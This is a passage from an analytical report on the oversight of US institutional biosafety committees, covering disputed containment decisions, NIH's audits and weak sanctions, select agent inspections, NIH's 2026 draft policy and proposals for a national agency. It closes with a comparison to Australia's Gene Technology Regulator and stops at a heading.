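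Studies that run at several institutions could supply more evidence, because each site's committee generally reviews the work separately, though a researcher would have to allow for differences between the sites. *Innovation in biosafety oversight* describes an agreement, organised through a Harvard research centre, that lets some institutions avoid repeated reviews by having one committee decide for the others. This guarantees a consistent answer, but it also removes the second opinion that might have exposed a mistake.

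### The Ebola material at Wisconsin

The strongest evidence of unjustified variation comes from the University of Wisconsin at Madison, where the committee approved work with copies of Ebola's genetic material at BSL-3. When the lead researcher, virologist Yoshihiro Kawaoka, later asked to use BSL-2, the university's biosafety officer, Jan Klein, asked NIH for guidance. NIH replied that the work needed BSL-4. The university, which had no BSL-4 laboratory, disagreed but halted the work on 28 October 2006, and Kawaoka moved the projects to a laboratory in Winnipeg, according to CIDRAP News' *Wisconsin lab broke Ebola rules, watchdog group says* (2007).

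| Who judged the material | Containment | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Kawaoka | BSL-2 | Colleagues at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used BSL-2 for the same material, according to an associate dean |
| The university's committee | BSL-3 | Its own risk assessment |
| NIH | BSL-4 | Its reading of the Guidelines |
| The head of the CDC's select agent programme | Less than BSL-4 for the CDC's own work, though he was unsure whether any of it took place at BSL-2 | The genetic material is much less hazardous than the virus |

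The committee and NIH were judging the same project in the same building, so local conditions cannot explain why their answers differed. In The EDU Ledger's *University of Wisconsin stopped Ebola study after NIH warning*, an Associated Press report, Klein blamed the wording of the rules and said NIH had read the Guidelines more broadly than the university had. She called the episode "more of a technical violation than a safety violation" and said nobody had been at risk, because the virus itself was never in the laboratory.

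NIH does not seem to have published its reasons, so what we know of them comes from the university and from emails that Edward Hammond's Sunshine Project posted online. An NIH spokesman told the Associated Press that he was looking into the matter, and the NIH institute for infectious diseases did not respond to CIDRAP News.

The CDC official's view supports Klein's assessment of the danger, but the committee also had to consider whether it had the authority to decide. The Guidelines gave committees little power to allow less containment than NIH required, so a committee with doubts about the required level should have asked NIH before it approved the work. Wisconsin asked NIH only when the researcher wanted to relax the precautions further.

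Hammond suspected favouritism. Kawaoka was one of the university's best-known scientists, and the university had recently promised to build a $9 million research institute to keep him from leaving. Klein denied that this had affected the review. She consulted NIH, and the university quickly complied with an answer it disliked. These actions count somewhat in the university's favour, but they cannot show why the committee members first approved the work.

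Knowing how other committees read the same rule would help explain the choice. Hammond told Congress that there was evidence of a similar situation at Tulane University, which also lacked a suitable laboratory, but Tulane's officials refused about half a dozen requests to explain their research. If Tulane's committee had independently made the same choice, the wording of the Guidelines would be a more likely cause than special treatment of Kawaoka.

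Biosafety professionals still complain about the wording of federal rules. According to Gillum and Vogel's white paper, the rules are so broad and ambiguous that institutions can apply them differently, and officials may later judge a good-faith decision by a stricter reading. The evidence is mostly testimony from practitioners, who may find it easier to blame the rules than their own judgement. But they also make the less flattering claim that unclear rules lead institutions to choose the precautions they can best defend to an outside reviewer, even if these do not make the work safer. The result could be too little containment at one institution and too much at another.

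### What committees choose to review

Committees also differ in which research they review. In Hammond's 2006 sample of 100 institutions with high-containment laboratories, 33 percent of the committees reviewed only recombinant DNA, while 60 percent also reviewed other hazardous biological work.

The difference is hard to justify on safety grounds, because an unmodified tuberculosis bacterium is just as infectious at an institution whose committee does not review work with it. However, another office may have checked some of the work that the committee did not review.

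Many committees have gone well beyond what NIH requires. Rainer and Cook (2016), in *Overcoming regulatory gaps in biological materials oversight by enhancing IBC protocol review*, call this "scope creep" and largely approve of it. Their main example is North Carolina State University, where the committee chair was approving every project alone in 2004. By the time they wrote, the university required committee approval for work with human blood, plant diseases and venom, among other things.

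The university's animal care committee once asked for a list of the snakes kept on campus for their venom, and received one in Latin. The snakes included cottonmouths, a spitting cobra and a twig snake. The biosafety committee took over the review and consulted a reptile specialist from the state zoo and a curator from the state science museum. It examined how staff handled the snakes and whether local hospitals could treat a bite. It then recommended returning some of the snakes to their owners because there was no antivenom, and the university did so immediately.

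Rules on recombinant DNA would not have helped the committee with the snakes, but it knew that it needed advice and found people who could give it. That takes time, and Rainer and Cook acknowledge that academic departments may not reward scientists for this work. They also doubt that a committee with the minimum five members could judge a large and varied programme. Their hypothetical example is a plant research centre whose projects range from crop diseases and soil microbes to mathematical modelling. They recommend a broader membership and a chair who is always free to consult outsiders.

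### Staff, training and expertise

Some committees have much more help than others. Johnson and Dobos (2019), in *The Evolving Landscape of Institutional Biosafety Committees and Biosafety Programs*, surveyed institutions across the United States and compared biosafety committees with those that review research on animals or people.

| What the staff supported | Institutions with at least one full-time employee for it |
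|---|---|
| Biosafety committee | 57% |
| Animal research committee | 86% |
| Human research board | 85% |
| Biosafety programme | 83% |

At most institutions, the biosafety officer also reported to a different administrative unit from the one that usually housed the committee. A committee may therefore depend on an officer whose priorities and budget another unit controls.

These figures show that committees have unequal resources, but not that they make unequal decisions. A small college with a few low-risk projects may not need a full-time administrator. But understaffing could easily produce unjustified differences in decisions, because a committee without time or expert help is more likely to accept the researcher's own assessment. Training varies too. The white paper describes much biosafety expertise as local and informal, so a committee could lose it when an experienced officer leaves.

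In February 2026, before NIH published its draft policy, some campus safety professionals told the agency that small institutions often struggle to staff their committees and would find it harder than large ones to take on a wider range of research, according to a meeting summary by NIH (2026). The draft would require every committee to review unmodified disease-causing agents as well as genetic engineering. Committees would then differ much less in what they review, but without more money the quality of their reviews might vary more.

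### Environmental release in the 1980s

In the 1980s the committees faced an unfamiliar hazard when scientists wanted to test genetically engineered organisms outdoors, as Gary Strobel did with his elm trees in Montana. NIH had designed the committees to keep such organisms inside laboratories. Field tests raised different questions, such as whether a microbe would spread and how it would affect other species.

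The Guidelines already required committees to review these releases, and federal officials expected them to do more of this work. But when GAO interviewed the officials in 1987, those at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), NIH and the Agricultural Research Service said the committees probably or definitely lacked the ability to assess a release. Some officials at two other agencies thought the committees could probably manage but might have difficulty. Several officials suggested adding ecologists or bringing in consultants.

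Although 45 percent of chairs considered a background in ecology very or moderately important, only one committee had an ecologist, according to the membership records.

About 70 percent of all chairs nevertheless saw little need to change their committee's membership. This was reasonable for most of them, because they did not expect any release proposals. The answers from the 38 chairs who expected proposals or were unsure are more troubling, because 28 saw little need for change and 27 believed they already had the necessary expertise available. They may have been counting on consultants, or on microbiologists who knew something about ecology. But 12 of the 38 had not read the federal government's 1986 framework for regulating biotechnology, which set out each agency's policy on such proposals.

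Most of the 11 chairs who admitted to a lack of expertise planned to change their committees' membership. The danger was probably greater at committees that did not recognise what expertise they lacked, since they had no reason to look for help. The committee at North Carolina State benefited from reptile specialists because it knew that it could not judge the snakes alone.

Only 13 of the 261 committees in the survey had reviewed any proposals for releases since January 1980, and they had reviewed 22 in total. They rejected some and approved others, with or without changes. GAO did not compare the risks of the proposals, so the different outcomes may have been entirely justified.

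Seven of the 13 chairs with experience said they were more comfortable reviewing a federal agency's assessment than making their own. But the officials expected the committees to make their own assessments before the agencies began their reviews. If nobody had settled who was responsible, each side could have relied on the other for the hardest part of the work. Communication was also poor. When the chair at Montana State asked to join the EPA's mailing list for changes to its rules, the agency told him it did not have one.

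This evidence shows that the government asked the committees to review a new hazard before they had the expertise to judge it, and that many of the chairs most likely to face that hazard were satisfied with the members they had. It does not establish that any committee approved a harmful release.

### Remedies proposed in 2026

NIH's draft policy would take some of the hardest decisions away from the committees. NIH would set the minimum containment for new, emerging or animal-borne agents that the federal laboratory safety manual does not cover. The draft's definition of a novel agent includes organisms that scientists create using synthetic biology together with artificial intelligence. The committee would send NIH a description of the agent and the planned experiments, its own risk assessment and any supporting data. It could not approve the work until NIH had authorised it, but could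 then add precautions to suit the building or the staff.

This division of labour makes sense because NIH could set the same minimum for every institution and leave justified differences to people who know the laboratory. It would still depend on someone at the institution recognising that an agent was novel. NIH would have to publish its decisions to allow lower containment for agents from risk groups 3 and 4, which would give other committees a precedent to follow. The draft does not, however, require NIH to publish its decisions on novel agents, with which committees would have the least experience.

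The draft is clearer than the Guidelines were for a case like Wisconsin's. It specifies that NIH must decide on a first request to lower containment for agents from risk groups 3 and 4, including weakened versions and versions that cannot multiply. A committee might still argue about whether copies of a virus's genetic material count as the agent.

For synthetic organisms with DNA or RNA from several sources, NIH would require researchers and committees to consider three things:

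- the risk groups of the organisms that the sequences came from
- what the sequences do, such as helping an organism to cause disease or spread
- whether the combination might be more dangerous than its parts

Committees would have to consider the highest risk group among the sources and how much of the genome came from each. They would start by assuming that every sequence works as it did in its original host, which would stop them from treating an organism as harmless just because nobody had seen it before. But two committees could consider the same factors and still choose different biosafety levels, because the draft does not specify how much weight to give each factor.

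NIH gives committees much less discretion over influenza. If a laboratory combines segments from several influenza viruses, the draft bases containment on the risk group of the virus that supplied most of them. A few segments from a more dangerous virus can still make the result hazardous, so NIH adds a stricter rule for any virus with genes from certain strains, including the 1918 pandemic virus. Fixed rules like these leave committees little room to disagree, but somebody has to know the hazard well enough to write the exceptions, which is seldom possible for an organism that nobody has made before.

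The draft sets a more modest requirement for environmental expertise. Committees that review gene drives would need a voting member who can assess ecological risk, although they could use a consultant if necessary. The policy would not cover outdoor releases because it applies only to laboratory research.

The draft would require committees to use templates for minutes and incident reports, which would make the committees easier to compare. But it includes no standard application form or risk assessment, so committees could still ask researchers different questions. Some of the campus safety professionals had asked for standard forms and procedures, mainly to reduce the committees' workload.

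ABSA International, the biosafety professionals' association, had asked NIH in March for a single framework for assessing risk, regardless of who funds the research. It also wanted training before any new policy took effect, and funding and authority comparable to those of the committees for animal and human research. It opposed requiring advanced degrees or professional credentials for biosafety officers, because they would be an unnecessary barrier to entering the profession. People often cannot obtain the credentials until mid-career and may not be able to afford them, and simpler biosafety programmes may not need them. ABSA also wanted each institution to set its own criteria for single-member review of moderate-risk work, whereas NIH's draft sets one national list of eligible research.

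Anonymous comments that the association attached to its letter show that the profession is divided over standardisation. One person complained of "wildly different interpretations of laboratory safety" among institutions. Another wanted an official online tool that would calculate a compulsory minimum biosafety level, so that scientists and managers could not negotiate it down. A third insisted that NIH should publish risk groups and let each institution set the biosafety level. Readers could "like" the comments, and the third received five likes while the proposal for an online tool received one, but these are too few votes to show much about the profession as a whole.

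Some microbiologists who met with NIH in February also suggested letting institutions lower containment in specific circumstances and giving biosafety officers more autonomy (NIH, 2026). The participants disagreed about whether the committees should review plant research that needs no Department of Agriculture permit.

A less contentious idea from the association's comments was an online database of biological agents and their risks, like the one Canada maintains. It would give a small college the same starting information as a large university, while leaving each committee to judge its own laboratory. NIH could then send the same mock application to a few dozen committees to see how much their answers still differed, but its draft does not propose this.

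## Who checks the committees: audit, sanctions and the laboratories out of reach

NIH learns about most committees from the institutions that run them, which send it the committee members' names, report accidents and answer questions when somebody complains. In an audit, the outside authority checks on its own initiative whether a reviewer does its work and does it well. NIH has made some use of every method in the table, but has given up only audit.

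| Method | Who starts it | What NIH can learn | NIH's use of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | The institution | Who sits on the committee | Compulsory, with an update every year |
| Self-assessment | The institution | Nothing, unless the institution shares the result | A voluntary checklist, issued in 2009 and revised in 2014 |
| Incident reporting | The institution, after an accident or violation | What went wrong, if somebody noticed and reported it | Compulsory |
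| Complaint handling | Someone outside NIH | Whether a particular accusation is true | Investigations of some complaints |
| Audit | NIH | Whether the committee finds and properly reviews the research it should | Site visits, announced in 2004, with at least one planned for 2014 |

NIH learns little from the yearly update. Hammond requested the NIH biosafety office's files under freedom of information law and found that the office often had no significant contact with a committee for years, apart from receiving a cover letter and the members' CVs. Some committees stayed on the office's list without sending even those. Institutions "may use" NIH's checklist, the *Institutional Biosafety Committee Self-Assessment Tool* (2014), but a neglectful institution is probably the least likely to do so.

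Institutions do not always report incidents, which limits what NIH can learn from them. Until shortly before a congressional hearing in October 2007, the University of Texas had told federal authorities about only 3 of its 15 reportable incidents since January 2000, according to *Written Testimony of Alan M Pearson* (2007). Pearson, who worked on biological weapons at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, submitted his evidence to the same hearing as Hammond.

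### The site visits

On 6 December 2004 the director of the NIH biosafety office wrote to every institution with NIH funding. In her letter, *Recombinant DNA Research and Institutional Biosafety Committees* (Patterson, 2004), she said that NIH would visit selected institutions over the coming year to find out how well committees were following the Guidelines and to teach institutions the rules. She urged institutions to check in the meantime that their researchers were registering projects.

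NIH planned to visit a representative sample of universities, companies, hospitals and government laboratories, with help from a contractor, the Constella Group. It would write to each institution in advance and agree a date. The institution then had to send two years of minutes, its emergency plans and a list of every registered project with its biosafety level. NIH also asked for any accident reports from the past five years. The visitors would interview the committee's chair, the safety officer, a senior administrator and several researchers. They might attend a committee meeting if the dates matched, but they would not routinely inspect laboratories. Afterwards NIH would send the institution its findings and work with it to correct any problems, but NIH did not expect to make follow-up visits.

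A visit like this should have exposed a committee that never met, because the institution would have had no minutes to send. It was less likely to uncover research never submitted to the committee, since the list of projects came from the committee's own files. NIH could have compared that list with its grants to the institution, but its account of the programme includes no such step.

NIH had not decided how many institutions to visit, and it does not appear to have published a total, a summary of its findings or an end date. Pearson told Congress in 2007 that the outcome was still unknown. He also said the NIH office had no authority to conduct inspections, so the visits presumably depended on institutions cooperating to keep their grants. The programme was still running in 2014, when Emory University's *Upcoming National Institutes of Health (NIH) Site Visit* (2014) notified staff of a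 visit on 18 March. Ten years earlier, Emory had been unable to show Hammond minutes of a single project review. NIH may have chosen the university for that reason or as part of its sample.

By 2022 NIH had stopped checking committees on its own initiative. Jessica Tucker of NIH told Undark that "we don't conduct audits, because that isn't really our role as a funder". She saw NIH's role as helping institutions with problems as they arose. Her office usually learned of a committee's difficulties from the thousands of questions it received by email each year. It would be likely to miss a committee that never met, since such a committee would have no questions to send.

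NIH once took a broader view of a funder's role. Between 2000 and 2004 it visited institutions to see how they were following its policies, and it published the findings as *Proactive Compliance Site Visits FY 2000-FY 2004*. OHRP, the office in NIH's parent department that protects people who take part in research, evaluates institutions' programmes as well as investigating accusations and reading incident reports. OHRP is a regulator, so its example does not settle what a funder should do, but the proactive visits show that NIH could audit its grant recipients when it wanted to.

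### The Venter Institute complaint

Without audits, NIH depended heavily on outsiders to tell it about failing committees. Hammond's project sent NIH about 150 written complaints between 2003 and 2007. The one he documented most fully concerned the Institute for Genomic Research in Maryland, later the Venter Institute. The institute had 400 research employees and typically about 150 active projects, but by July 2004 its biosafety committee had met only twice and had spent one of those meetings on the format of its paperwork.

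Hammond complained that month. On 25 October, the NIH biosafety office wrote to the committee's chair to ask, among other things, whether the committee was reviewing research. The institute replied on 13 December. It wrote that its first NIH-funded recombinant DNA project had begun in early 1996, but that the committee "did not formally meet" in its first years. The institute had now found nine projects that the committee had not properly registered or reviewed. It had another 116 genetic engineering projects that it believed did not need the committee's oversight.

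The committee reviewed the nine projects retroactively in January 2005. At least five combined recombinant DNA with potential biological weapons agents, including the organisms that cause plague and glanders, though none involved large quantities of a pathogen. An NIH employee telephoned to confirm that the review had taken place. On 13 May NIH thanked the institute for its "helpful response" and closed the case.

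In June NIH announced that one of the scientists responsible for the unreviewed work would join a new national advisory board on biosecurity. The institute continued to receive NIH grants, some for projects led by the same people. When Hammond asked for minutes again in July 2006, the committee had none from after January 2005. According to Hammond, NIH was telling committees to meet at least once a year.

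The letters and minutes Hammond obtained do not establish his claim that NIH "rewarded" the institute with the board appointment, and NIH may have just wanted a genome scientist. NIH's inquiry also did some good, because without it the nine projects might never have been reviewed. But Hammond found no sign in the correspondence that NIH had checked the other 116. An institute that had neglected its committee for years was therefore the only judge of which experiments had needed review. NIH also did not make sure that the committee kept meeting.

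The Salk Institute in California was slower still. Hammond complained about its inactive committee on 1 September 2004, and two years later Salk had not yet gone through its research to count the projects the committee had missed.

NIH thought that many universities had misunderstood its broadly written rules, according to GMWatch's *Breaches in biosafety approvals at major research universities* (2005), a reposted press article. If so, letters and clearer guidance were a sensible response, and they persuaded some universities to start holding meetings. But misunderstanding seems unlikely to explain nine years in which the Venter Institute's committee reviewed almost nothing.

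### Forty complaints and no known cut in funding

By 1 September 2007, the complaints that Hammond had made the previous November about 40 private-sector committees stood as follows.

| Outcome | Committees |
|---|---|
| The company released at least some minutes | 8 |
| The company withdrew or deactivated its registration and released none | 17 |
| The company said it had never received the requests | 5 |
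| The company said it had suspended the research | 1 |
| NIH had not yet answered the complaint | 9 |

About two companies left the system for each one that released minutes. The companies that left may have kept their committees, so their research did not necessarily become less safe, but NIH could no longer ask them about it. A regulator has to be careful about how much it demands of companies that can leave at will. That may be one reason NIH was slow to press the remaining nine, although ten months is a long time to leave a complaint unanswered.

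NIH has stronger powers over institutions that need its money. Patterson warned them in a 2004 letter that NIH could suspend or end their funding for recombinant DNA research, or require its approval for any or all of their projects. Hammond told Congress he could not identify a single case in which the NIH office had suspended an institution's funding over its committee. Pearson said more cautiously that NIH had "rarely if ever" used its financial power to enforce the Guidelines, except in gene therapy.

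Both men were critics, and NIH may have imposed penalties without announcing them. But no later case seems to have become public either. In 2022 Undark still described NIH's power to withdraw funding as existing "at least in theory".

The penalty is awkward to use. If NIH had suspended a large university's genetic engineering grants, it would have stopped research it had chosen to support, including the work of many scientists who had followed the rules. If it had taken over the approval of every project, its own staff would have had to do the committee's job. At Virginia Tech, NIH instead made the committee repeat its reviews, and according to Zach Adelman, the committee improved. That remedy suits a university that is willing to change, but NIH cannot fine one that isn't.

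### Laboratories without NIH money

NIH applies its rules as conditions of its grants, so it cannot impose them on a laboratory that takes no NIH money, even if the work there is just as dangerous as at a funded one. If an institution receives NIH funding for genetic engineering, the rules also cover its privately funded projects. The Trans-Federal Task Force on Optimizing Biosafety and Biocontainment Oversight (2009) explained that a biosafety programme works only if all the researchers at a site follow it.

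Gene therapy trials are an exception, because NIH funds so many of those involved. According to ACRP's *Highlighting the Growing Importance of Institutional Biosafety Committees in Clinical Research* (2022), a trial can need a committee's approval if NIH helped pay for the product or funds the sponsor or the trial site, even if the site's grant is for something else. A drug company may therefore need a committee for a trial at a university hospital but not for the laboratory where it made the drug.

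In 2006 Hammond checked how many of the 20 leading independent biotechnology companies had volunteered, and found that five had registered a committee with NIH: Chiron, Genencor, Genentech, Genzyme and Millennium. Of these, only Genzyme and Millennium answered his request for minutes, which was his test of compliance. Both were based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a city ordinance made NIH's rules compulsory. Amgen, the largest of the 20, had not registered. Merck, Pfizer and several other large companies had once registered committees but had since left.

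These figures measure participation and openness, not how safely the companies worked. An unregistered company with no NIH funding was not breaking any NIH rule and may have had an excellent committee of its own, but nobody outside the company could tell whether it did.

The Departments of Agriculture and Energy required their laboratories to follow the Guidelines, but Hammond found that two national laboratories, Argonne and Pacific Northwest, had no registered committee until he pointed this out. The Department of Agriculture also estimated that it held signed promises to follow the Guidelines for only half of its relevant grants. A grant condition has little effect if the funder does not ask whether recipients are meeting it.

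Nobody appears to have repeated Hammond's check of the biotechnology companies, so the current share is unknown. NIH now publishes its list of committees, which would make the count easy. The law has hardly changed. Gillum, Moritz and Koblentz (2024), in *Establishing a national biosafety and biosecurity agency for the United States*, point out that many federal policies still cover only federally funded research, although private research on pathogens has grown significantly. They call the exclusion of nearly all private work from the oversight of dual-use research "an increasingly large loophole". They cite an illegal laboratory in Reedley, California, discovered by luck, where a company was storing human pathogens without proper precautions.

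Private laboratories must still obey some laws. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects workers, can inspect them and impose penalties. According to the task force, it carried out about 1,577 inspections of research facilities between 1995 and 2007, but few were at high-containment laboratories. OSHA made about 1,143 of the visits in response to events such as complaints, accidents or referrals from other agencies. Its inspectors look for hazards to staff and do not decide whether an experiment should go ahead or at what biosafety level.

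### Inspectors with legal powers

The Federal Select Agent Program has legal authority over private laboratories. It covers a list of pathogens and toxins that could pose a severe threat to people, animals or crops. Congress created the programme in 1996 to control transfers of these agents, and extended it to possession and use after the anthrax attacks of 2001. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture run it together. By February 2009, about 390 organisations were certified to work with select agents and 15,300 people were cleared to handle them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories*.

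Inspectors visit a laboratory before it receives its certificate and again when the certificate comes up for renewal, and they can also arrive unannounced. The CDC reported 820 inspections between 2003 and May 2009, and the Department of Agriculture reported 268. The government can suspend a certificate, and by 2009 it had fined 12 organisations a total of $1,887,000. NIH has no comparable record of inspections or penalties for biosafety committees.

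CDC inspectors missed serious violations at Texas A&M University. In February 2006, a researcher became infected with *Brucella*, a bacterium that causes a lasting fever, after experiments with a chamber that produces an infectious mist. The researcher did not have federal permission to handle the bacterium, and the university did not report the infection. The CDC carried out a routine inspection later that year and noticed neither violation. It also missed a 2004 accident with a contaminated needle, several exposures to the bacterium that causes Q fever, and poor ventilation of the chamber.

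Hammond uncovered the infection through the state's public information law. After he publicised his findings, the CDC returned in April and July 2007 and found many more violations. It also suspended the university's certificate that year.

He partly blamed the university's "obvious lack of candor", which would have made any inspector's job harder. He also questioned the CDC's use of contractors, including the Constella Group, which NIH had hired to help with its own site visits. The inspectors did far better once they knew what to look for, which suggests that routine visits work best alongside complaints, public records and staff willing to speak up.

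Other universities besides Texas A&M had problems. When the health department's inspector general examined 15 universities that worked with select agents, 11 did not fully comply with the rules. Pearson reports that all 11 had weak security controls and that three of the 15 had deficient training. The inspector general also examined eight other laboratories, some of them private, and none complied fully. Regular inspection therefore did not produce full compliance, though we cannot know how the same laboratories would have behaved without it. A second authority was at least checking the inspectors' work, while nobody was checking NIH's oversight of the committees.

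Punishing one university may also have led others to report more accidents. The CDC had been receiving about 20 accident reports a year since 2004, but it received 32 between April and late September 2007, after the Texas A&M story broke. Fear of suspension could explain the rise, but so could newspaper coverage. In either case, laboratories probably became more willing to report accidents rather than more dangerous.

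The Select Agent Program could not simply replace the committees. Pearson noted that it did not require anyone at the institution to review the safety of each project, and it does not cover dangerous agents missing from its list. It was also more secretive than the committees. The CDC refused to release its inspection reports, and when Hammond asked for the one on Texas A&M, it would not confirm that the report existed, although a newspaper had already put it online.

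### What NIH would check under the draft policy

NIH's draft policy of August 2026 would replace the annual roster with an assurance lasting up to four years. No research under the policy could take place without one, and NIH could restrict or withdraw an assurance. This might give NIH a more flexible penalty than cutting grants if it were willing, for example, to restrict work at a single laboratory. But an assurance is still a promise, and the fake device company in GAO's undercover test obtained one for human research.

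NIH would hear about serious incidents sooner. According to a comparison by NIH (2026), institutions must now report known exposures at BSL-2, and known or possible ones at BSL-3 and BSL-4, immediately, and have 30 days to report other significant problems. The draft would require notice of every reportable incident within 24 hours and a full report within 30 days. Reportable incidents would include:

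- any confirmed or possible infection acquired in the laboratory
- an escape that could put the community at risk
- a failure of equipment at BSL-3 or BSL-4 that might have released something, even if the backup system worked
- research without the committee's approval, at any biosafety level

The last of these would have applied to the Venter Institute's nine projects. The draft is more lenient on some minor accidents. If a worker at BSL-2 needed only first aid, the committee would handle the incident and post a report but would not have to tell NIH. Most of these duties would fall to the committee, so one that had stopped meeting would have difficulty reporting that research was going ahead without its approval.

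The new national data centre would not fill this gap. It would remove the names of institutions, so NIH could use its data to see that a kind of accident was becoming more common, but not to decide which committee to visit.

The draft's sanctions look much like the current ones. NIH could attach special conditions to a grant or end it, and could consider violations when deciding on future funding. The draft adds no fines, which would probably need an act of Congress.

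The draft policy would cover more institutions as well as more kinds of research. Any NIH funding would bring an institution under the rules, whereas today the funding must be for genetic engineering. The draft leaves out genetically modified plants and plant diseases that do not affect people. Research under another federal agency's authority could proceed under that agency's oversight once it had the necessary approvals. Laboratories without NIH money would still not be covered, although NIH encourages them to follow the policy and has asked for ideas on how to persuade them.

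NIH's draft does not list routine inspections or audits among the agency's duties. NIH would approve assurances, decide some containment levels, respond to incidents and publish a yearly summary of them. Each institution's own safety officer would inspect its laboratories, and the committee or its staff would check that approved projects kept to their conditions. NIH could still resume its site visits but would not have to.

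### Proposals for an independent agency

Critics and biosafety professionals have long wanted a stronger overseer. Before Richard Ebright called for an independent regulator, Pearson asked Congress in 2007 to require licenses and audits for every BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratory in the country, and to consider moving the responsibilities of the CDC and NIH into one office under the health secretary. In 2009 the task force proposed a federal body to coordinate oversight of these laboratories, a national register of them, and compulsory compliance with the NIH Guidelines in every sector, including private industry. It acknowledged that this might require new legislation and would depend on funding.

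In 2024, Gillum, Moritz and Koblentz made the most detailed proposal. Their National Biosafety and Biosecurity Agency would take over the Select Agent Program and the oversight of dual-use research, among other duties, and would cover private laboratories. It would be independent of any agency that funds biology. Two of the three have run university biosafety programmes, so they were asking for stricter supervision of institutions like their own, though a new agency would also raise the standing of their profession.

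They based the design on five features that GAO considers necessary for effective oversight. Neither of the existing systems has all five.

| Feature | NIH's oversight of committees | Federal Select Agent Program |
|---|---|---|
| Independence from those it oversees | Weak, because NIH funds much of the research | Partial, because the CDC and the Department of Agriculture have laboratories of their own |
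| Ability to check compliance | No routine audits | Regular inspections |
| Technical expertise | Strong | Pearson questioned the inspectors' skills in 2007 |
| Openness | Minutes online since June 2025 | Inspection reports withheld in 2007 |
| Power to enforce | Conditions on grants | Fines, suspension and, for some offences, prosecution |

The case against a new agency is partly practical. Congress would have to pass a law and move staff and programmes out of several departments, and Gillum and his co-authors expect legal, logistical and political obstacles. Oversight could suffer during the move. The Congressional Research Service also warned in 2009 that stricter regulation could slow research on vaccines and treatments, put American companies at a disadvantage and discourage foreign collaborators. The Select Agent Program offers some evidence for this. About 200 organisations gave up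 or destroyed their collections instead of registering. Some may have had no need for dangerous pathogens, in which case the country became safer, but others may have abandoned useful work.

A single agency might also reduce paperwork. In March 2026 ABSA International, the biosafety professionals' association, asked NIH to look for places where its new policy would duplicate or conflict with existing rules. Gillum and his co-authors promise researchers a "one-stop shop". They would make rules compulsory for the riskiest work and rely more on guidance for the rest, which would limit the burden on laboratories doing lower-risk work, such as making mouse cells glow.

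Independence and legal powers are not enough, since the CDC had both when its inspectors missed the *Brucella* infection at Texas A&M. A new agency would also need skilled inspectors and sources of information other than the laboratory's own account. But it could enter private laboratories, which NIH cannot do no matter how diligent it becomes.

NIH could start auditing the committees it already oversees without waiting for Congress. It knows which projects it funds at each institution, and the committees' minutes are now online. Its staff could choose a few dozen institutions at random and look for each relevant grant in the minutes, as Hammond tried to do from outside with much poorer records.

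## Committees under a public regulator: Australia and Boston

The American committees may have failed because institutions cannot be trusted to review their own research, or because nobody checked that they were reviewing it. Australia and the city of Boston can help separate these explanations. Both rely on institutional biosafety committees, but in each a public authority inspects the laboratories and makes some of the riskiest decisions itself.

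### Australia's Gene Technology Act

Australia also relied on voluntary guidelines, run by a national advisory committee, until the Gene Technology Act 2000 made the rules enforceable and created an independent Gene Technology Regulator, according to *20 Years of Legislation*. The Regulator's office (OGTR) marked its 25th anniversary in June 2026 (OGTR, 2026). The Regulator answers directly to Parliament, although the health department supplies the staff. The Act makes it an offence to work with a genetically modified organism without authorisation, and it applies to companies as well as universities.

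An organisation must be accredited before it does licensed work, and accreditation requires access to a properly constituted and resourced committee. OGTR's *Operations of the Gene Technology Regulator Annual Report 2024–25* (2025) lists 221 accredited organisations in June 2025. The Regulator also certifies laboratories, greenhouses and animal houses at four physical containment levels, PC1 to PC4, which resemble biosafety levels. There were 2,309 certified facilities, most of them PC2 laboratories. Certificates for the highest-containment facilities generally last three years, and inspectors visit before renewal.

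The Act then sorts the work itself by risk.

| Type of work | Who decides | Authorisations in 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt work, such as routine experiments with harmless laboratory strains | Nobody | Not counted |
| Low-risk work in certified facilities | The committee, for up to five years | 751 notified to the Regulator |
| Riskier contained work, including many gene therapy trials | The Regulator, after the committee has reviewed the application | 32 licences |
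| Release into the environment, such as a field trial of modified wheat | The Regulator, after the committee's review and wider consultation | 12 licences |

Committees therefore made about 17 decisions of their own for every licence the Regulator issued. An organisation has until 30 September to report everything its committee assessed in the financial year that ended in June, so a project assessed in early July could run for almost 15 months before the Regulator heard about it.

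Australia delegates most decisions, as NIH does, but sets a lower threshold for central review. In February 2025, for example, the Regulator licensed a University of Melbourne project on gene drives in the malaria parasite. Under the NIH Guidelines, a local committee could approve such laboratory work without asking NIH.

### What the Australian inspectors found

OGTR reports 243 monitoring visits in 2024–25, but the visits it lists add up to 145. The difference of 98 equals the number of reports of possible violations the office assessed that year, so it may have added those to the total by mistake. Of the 145 visits, 128 were inspections of certified facilities.

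That is between 5 and 6 percent of the certified facilities. At this pace, inspectors would need 18 years to visit each one once, but they concentrate on the more dangerous work. They made four inspections at the country's five PC4 facilities and visited 13 of the 31 field trial sites. They also carried out 19 separate inspections of high-containment and large-scale facilities whose certificates were due for renewal.

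| What the Regulator's office examined | Findings of non-compliance, 2024–25 |
|---|---|
| Licences for contained work | 5 licences |
| Licences for release into the environment | 4 licences |
| Low-risk work that committees had assessed | 6 cases |
| Certified facilities | 18 facilities, with 87 separate problems |

Most of the problems in certified facilities concerned the building or how people worked in it. OGTR does not call any of these findings a breach, because it uses that word only after an investigation has proved one, and it conducted no investigations that year.

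The findings range from late paperwork to poor control of the organisms. The University of Queensland held a licence to study toxins from the Australian paralysis tick. It let people who had not been trained in the licence's conditions take modified organisms out of storage, and let an untrained contractor remove them for disposal. Some of the organisms had been outside a certified facility without proper labels, and the university could not produce a record of their disposal. The university reported these failures itself, but later than it should have. OGTR found no additional risk to people or the environment, because the staff had double-bagged the material and the contractor had burned it.

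The university changed its procedures and OGTR took no further action. OGTR calls this approach "cooperative compliance", with an emphasis on education. But after eight modified canola plants that should already have been destroyed flowered on a Monsanto trial site, OGTR made the company inspect the site more often and send only senior staff. The Australian regulator can tighten the conditions on one site, whereas NIH has few penalties between sending a letter and withdrawing a grant.

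The OGTR also publishes the names of organisations it inspects. Its *Quarterly activities report for April* (2025) lists two organisations with certified facilities and no inspections of environmental releases that quarter, so readers can see when inspectors have been less active.

### Weak points in the Australian system

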